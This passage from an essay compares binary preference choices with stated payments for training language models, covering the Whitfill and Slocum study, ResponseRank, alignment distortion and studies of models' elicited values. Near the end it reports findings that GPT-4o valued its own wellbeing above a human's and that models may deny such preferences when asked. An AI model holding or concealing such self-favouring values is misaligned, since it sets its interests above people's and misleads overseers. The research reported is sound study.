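Contestants in the 2026 round face the same incentive. Several entries in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describe the jury's weights as the target or as ground truth, and the organisers hold back new jury answers for the final scoring, which is a sound test of whether a model can predict jurors. Gasquez proposes using jurors' pairwise choices to compare whole methods of dividing money, and always including a simple baseline, such as weights that an expert writes down in ten minutes. A complicated method that can't beat this baseline is not worth running, but beating it would only show that the method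 matches the jurors' opinions more closely.

Objective measures can also miss what makes work valuable. One contestant ranked the 98 projects by how much other software depends on them and found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the jury's weights. The jurors gave high values to the programs that run Ethereum and to its specifications, though other code on the list doesn't depend on them. Counting papers has a similar weakness, since an experiment that saves a field from a mistaken theory may produce only one paper.

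A slower evaluation is probably the best standard available. Sempere suggests having a separate group, or one person with known good judgment, value the same grants independently. A funder with 100 projects could pick ten at random, spend several weeks on an explicit model of each, and compare the quick ratios with the results. The models would contain guesses too, but an outsider could examine each guess separately.

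Judges could also split a ratio into factors, as Leech did with *Superintelligence*, and check the ones for which data exist. His claim that the book has 100,000 times as many readers as a wiki stub could be compared with sales and page views. If experts are usually off by a factor of 10 on readership, there is little reason to trust them more on importance or novelty, which can't be checked this way.

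## Does asking for strength of preference help to specify what an AI should optimise?

Training a language model on people's preferences improves some responses but makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while they trained a model on people's choices. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. To tell whether such a trade is worth making, developers need to know how much better one response is than another, but they have usually asked people only which one is better.

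### Why developers settled on choices

A program can learn to play a video game from the score, but a helpful answer has no such score, so people have to judge its quality. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better, rather than using the more obvious method of having them rate each one. Developers of language models later adopted this approach, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes replacing scores with comparisons as the central step in training on human feedback.

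Whitfill and Slocum report that researchers avoided numbers because they expected them to be noisy, tiring to give and inconsistent between people. The jurors who named punitive damages in dollars show that the last worry was reasonable. Choices are also enough for many simple tasks. If a simulated robot only has to learn a backflip, its developers need to find the best backflip, but they don't need to measure how much worse the others are. But a general assistant uses the same network to answer medical questions, fix code and write poems, so its developers have to decide which improvements matter most.

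### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that binary choices can't always identify the best model, using just two prompts and two candidate models. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, Model 2 writes the better birthday poem, and the models are otherwise identical.

Two developers both prefer Model 1's medical answer and Model 2's poem. One prefers Model 1 overall because she cares more about the medical answer, while the other prefers Model 2 because he cares more about the poem. They make the same choice whenever they compare two responses to the same prompt, so their data is identical. A training method will therefore produce the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model. Collecting more of these comparisons wouldn't help, since the developers would agree on those too.

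In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while its rival is better on two other prompts by 0.2 each. The rival leads two to one if we count wins, but the first model leads 100 to 0.4 if we add up the improvements.

The theorem has two important limits. First, it assumes that people always choose the response they think is better. If they sometimes waver, how often they choose each response may give some information about the strength of their preference, though that information is often misleading. Second, the theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. "Would you rather have the better medical answer or the better poem?" also asks for a binary choice, and the answer would show which developer is which. A choice between the two whole models would show this too, but Whitfill and Slocum think a person might need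 weeks to choose between two real models. The usual data contain no comparisons between improvements on different prompts, and one way to provide them is to put a number on each improvement.

### Which ratios of rewards have a meaning?

Those numbers need less structure than one might expect. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a developer's preferences between models obey axioms like the ones behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. The value of a model π is then

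V(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. Each prompt appears once in the sum, so its rewards also have to reflect how often users send it.

Two sets of rewards, r and r′, lead to the same preferences between models exactly when

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some constants b(x). The multiplier a must be the same for every prompt, but each prompt can have its own constant. In this example, a is 2, and b is 100 for the medical question and 0 for the poem.

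| Response | Reward r | Equivalent reward r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Worse medical answer | 10 | 120 |
| Better medical answer | 60 | 220 |
| Worse poem | 10 | 20 |
| Better poem | 20 | 40 |

The medical improvement is 5 times as large as the improvement to the poem in both columns (50 against 10, and 100 against 20). But the better medical answer has 3 times the reward of the better poem in one column and 5.5 times in the other. So only ratios of improvements, not of raw rewards, are meaningful. Whether the medical answer is "better than" the poem also has no answer, because every model has to respond to both prompts. Adding 100 to the reward of every medical answer raises every model's score by 100 and changes no decision.

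This is Wolfert's ratio of two differences, with a separate baseline for each. A developer who compares improvements doesn't need the common zero that a foundation needs to divide money in proportion to the value of whole reports. But the developer does need a common multiplier, which can't be inferred from choices between responses to the same prompt. If people always make the same choice between the same two responses, one could multiply all the rewards for the medical question by 1,000, leave the poem's rewards unchanged, and still predict every choice correctly.

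### Paying for a better response

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask people what an improvement is worth in money. Labellers saw a prompt with two responses, picked the better one, and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Training then looks for the rewards that minimise

Σ [r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − payment]²

With enough accurate payments, this method recovers the rewards except for the multiplier and the constants, so it always finds the best available model. Payments of $50 and $10 imply that one improvement is 5 times as valuable as the other, although nobody has judged a ratio. In part of the data, labellers did judge ratios, by valuing each improvement relative to a reference improvement set at 1. The researchers pooled the two kinds of label, so we can't tell which worked better.

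The dataset has more than 25,000 judgments from five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers. The labellers estimated that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone, but nobody timed them. Their numbers look sensible in the two examples the paper prints. For a question about data structures, going from a bare spreadsheet error message to a full answer was valued at 6.34. For a question about the nuclear family, going from one accurate answer to a slightly more formal one was valued at 0.13, about a fiftieth as much.

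To check that the amounts contained more than noise, the researchers trained one model on payments and another on choices, then used both to predict payments they had held back. The model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower squared error, but it had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. The result shows that the labellers' payments follow a learnable pattern, though part of that pattern may be the habits of five people. On a small set of examples that several of them judged, they agreed about 67% of the time.

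The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that real payments don't differ greatly from hypothetical ones. A uniform exaggeration would do no harm, because it would only change a, but people may exaggerate more for some kinds of improvement than for others. The method also assumes that value is linear in money, so that an improvement for which someone would pay $50 is worth 5 times as much to them as one for which they would pay $10. This is reasonable for small sums, but much less so when a medical answer could kill someone, because the labeller's budget limits the payment and the person at risk is somebody else.

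Labellers with more money may also pay more for everything. To correct for this, the researchers divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which removes a personal multiplier like the ones that separated the jurors. But if one labeller happens to see mostly dangerous errors and another mostly typos, the division also makes their improvements look about equally important.

### Did payments produce better models?

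The researchers compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with their own version, CDPO. DPO trains a language model on choices without building a separate reward model, while CDPO trains on payments instead of choices.

In the paper's most direct test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge each model as a whole. The labeller chose between the responses to each prompt, named a payment for each improvement, and then said which model was better overall. Selecting a model by the payments matched the labeller's overall preference in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% when selecting by the choices.

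The two methods agreed in 353 of those cases, so choices were usually enough. In the other 48, payments were right 44 times and choices 16 times. These figures add up to more than 48, presumably because the labeller was indifferent in 12 cases and the researchers counted either model as correct. Without those 12 cases, payments were right 32 times and choices 4 times.

This is good evidence that payments contain information about trade-offs that choices lack. But each labeller supplied both the payments and the verdict, so the test partly measures whether labellers are consistent. A labeller could have added up the three payments and reported the total. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which makes the size of the gap less trustworthy.

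A second experiment replaced the labellers with a reward model that supplied an exact value for every response. Training on the sizes of the gaps between values led to 50% more reward than training on choices. It also did better after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after 14,000, which suggests that a few accurate payments could work better than many more choices, though human payments are far from exact.

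The third experiment used the real payments to train Mistral-7B, a small, old model. For the first four rows of this table, the researchers checked whether the trained model favoured the response that people preferred.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by size of payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Examples where the difference was substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
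| Examples where the difference was style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of test prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As one would hope, the model trained on payments was less accurate on style than the one trained on choices, but more accurate on substance and on the examples with large payments. But guessing would score 50% in the first row, so neither model had learned much about people's preferences overall. The paper correctly describes the Arena-Hard result as a gain of almost 55%, but the better model still lost about 94 contests in 100. The results also depended on how strongly training penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a weaker penalty, the model trained on payments scored 65% in the first row and the one trained on choices scored 50%. With a stronger penalty, both scored 34%, which is worse than guessing.

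### Cheaper signs of strength

Some training methods already adjust for the strength of a preference, even though people don't report it. Two of them, ODPO and REBEL, take the strength from a reward model. But that reward model was trained only on choices, so Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies to these methods too.

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to infer strength of preference from signs such as response times. It ranks one person's comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest and adds a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. Each comparison's score, s, is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability that a comparison ranks first is its exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all items in the ranking. Each later place is filled by the same rule, using only the items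 that remain. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed ranking as probable as possible. Having the dummy item last pushes every comparison's s above 0, so that the preferred response gets the higher reward, and the order of the comparisons pushes s higher for stronger preferences. If a ranking contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tried them on a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The researchers suspect the times were uninformative because the workers also had to fill in other ratings and explain their choices. The workers had also labelled each preference as slight or clear, but using those labels raised the score on a standard test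 of reward models by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Agreement was the most useful signal. Four workers had judged each pair, and treating unanimous preferences as stronger raised the score by 3 points. This gain may have little to do with strength, since agreement has the same weakness as frequency. But agreement does show that a label is reliable, and training benefits from relying more on reliable labels. The test also measures whether a reward model recognises better responses, not whether it correctly weighs an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another.

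Another option is to ask people to grade each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model to give each response a probability for every score on a short scale, and uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to shift those probabilities to the right part of the scale. The labels raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1 point on three benchmarks. Because they are absolute scores, they can also help a developer decide whether a response is good enough to show to users. But they don't measure how much more it matters to replace a bad diagnosis with a good one than to replace a bad poem with a good one.

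### When users want different things

Whitfill and Slocum consider one developer who has to make trade-offs between many prompts, whereas Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider many users who disagree about the responses to one prompt. Each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response. Users choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by β, so a higher β makes them more likely to choose the response that gives them more utility. If β is 5, a user who gets 1 from one response and 0 from the other chooses the better one 99% of the time. A training method's "distortion" is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

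If developers could collect many choices from each user, they could work out that user's utilities, apart from a constant. In practice a user may compare only one pair. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method then has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. For β = 5 this is about 2.5.

The proof describes a minority with a strong preference. Suppose people ask whether a common painkiller is safe, and one possible response includes a long warning about a rare condition. The warning is vital for 9.2% of users, who get a utility of 1 from that response and 0 from all the others. The rest find the warning slightly annoying, and get 0 from that response and 0.04 from each of the others. The response with the warning has an average utility of 0.092, compared with about 0.036 for each of the others.

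The choices don't show this. Members of the minority care 25 times as much, but they pick the warning 99% of the time, while the majority reject it 55% of the time. Those rates are 49 and 5 percentage points above an even split, so each minority member's preference counts only about 10 times as much, just enough to offset the majority's larger numbers. Every response therefore beats every other half the time, and no method can identify the one with the warning from these choices.

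RLHF can do considerably worse than this minimum. Suppose most of the data compare responses A and B with a popular response C that the original model almost never gives. The rewards for A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C. If training must keep the model close to its original behaviour, C stays rare, and the model has to choose between A and B using rewards that are a poor guide to which is better on average. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with β. DPO has the same problem. This is unsurprising because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, DPO changes how the reward enters training without settling whose preferences count.

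An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion that the theorem allows. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture the developers permit. This makes better use of the choices, but it can't recover how strongly the minority prefers a response, because the choices don't record that.

Asking users how strongly they feel would help only if their answers were on a common scale. Ratio judgments don't provide one, because someone who says that the warning improves the answer 10 times as much as better formatting is comparing two improvements for themselves, not their needs with another person's. The amounts people would pay can be compared, but they give more weight to people with more money. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation removes that advantage, but requires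 assuming that everyone has about the same amount at stake.

### Exchange rates in a model's own choices

Researchers have also used choices to find out what a trained model values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the answers. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

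To estimate exchange rates, they varied the quantities. A model might have to choose between saving some number of people in Japan and a larger number in the United States. For each group X, they fitted a curve to the estimated utility of saving N people,

U_X(N) = a_X · ln N + b_X

and calculated how many people from one group had the same utility as a given number from another. By this method, GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth about 10 American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

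An exchange rate of this kind is a ratio of numbers of people, so it doesn't require the utilities to have a true zero. But the fitted curve can turn a small gap in utility into a large ratio. If two groups have the same slope a, the rate between them is

exp[(b_X − b_Y) / a]

If the rate is 10, halving the gap between the two curves reduces it to 3.2. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake.

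The question is also ambiguous. It asks which state of the world is preferable, without specifying that the people in the other option will die. A model could treat the two options as pieces of news and pick the more surprising or welcome one, instead of deciding whom to save.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether forcing a choice had created the preference. When GPT-4o compared the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some over others, as in the original study. When a fifth option, "no preference", was added, it chose that option for every pair. The format therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't fully explain the exchange rates. The new questions seem to have compared countries without varying the number of people, and a model that is only breaking ties between countries should still save ten people rather than one. Mazeika and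 colleagues had also warned that a model may deny having such preferences when asked directly. The neutral answers may reflect GPT-4o's learned responses about equality rather than how it would choose.

Fitting one curve per group also hides contradictions, because the fitted curves always agree with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions by asking six models directly for amounts of money. The models read a description of a traveller or tenant and estimated what that person would pay for various flights, hotels and apartments. Suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $350, and up to $340 for flight B, which costs $320. The person would gain $50 from A and $20 from B. If the model is then asked what change in B's price would make the two offers equally attractive,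 it should answer a $30 cut.

This is the additive counterpart of multiplicative consistency, and the models failed the test. The discrepancies were large, especially between questions about one item and questions about two, and they remained after averaging many answers to each question. If developers replace human labellers with a model that gives payment amounts, the results will probably depend on how they ask the questions.

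The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the choice method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but leaves out the quantities. The models choose between people, companies or countries, for example by naming the country whose growing influence they would welcome more. The results are Bradley-Terry strengths on the chess rating scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the model will choose the higher-rated country, not that it values that country ten times as much, although the data files have "exchange rates" in their names.

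Such preferences may not affect anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that the choices of seven recent models fit a coherent ranking, which predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

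When the prompt urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models could have done better work. Offering to fund something plainly harmful made the work worse, so extreme stakes can matter. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and the requests they refused. A model that ranks one country's people above another's may therefore write equally good essays for both and still recommend different charities.
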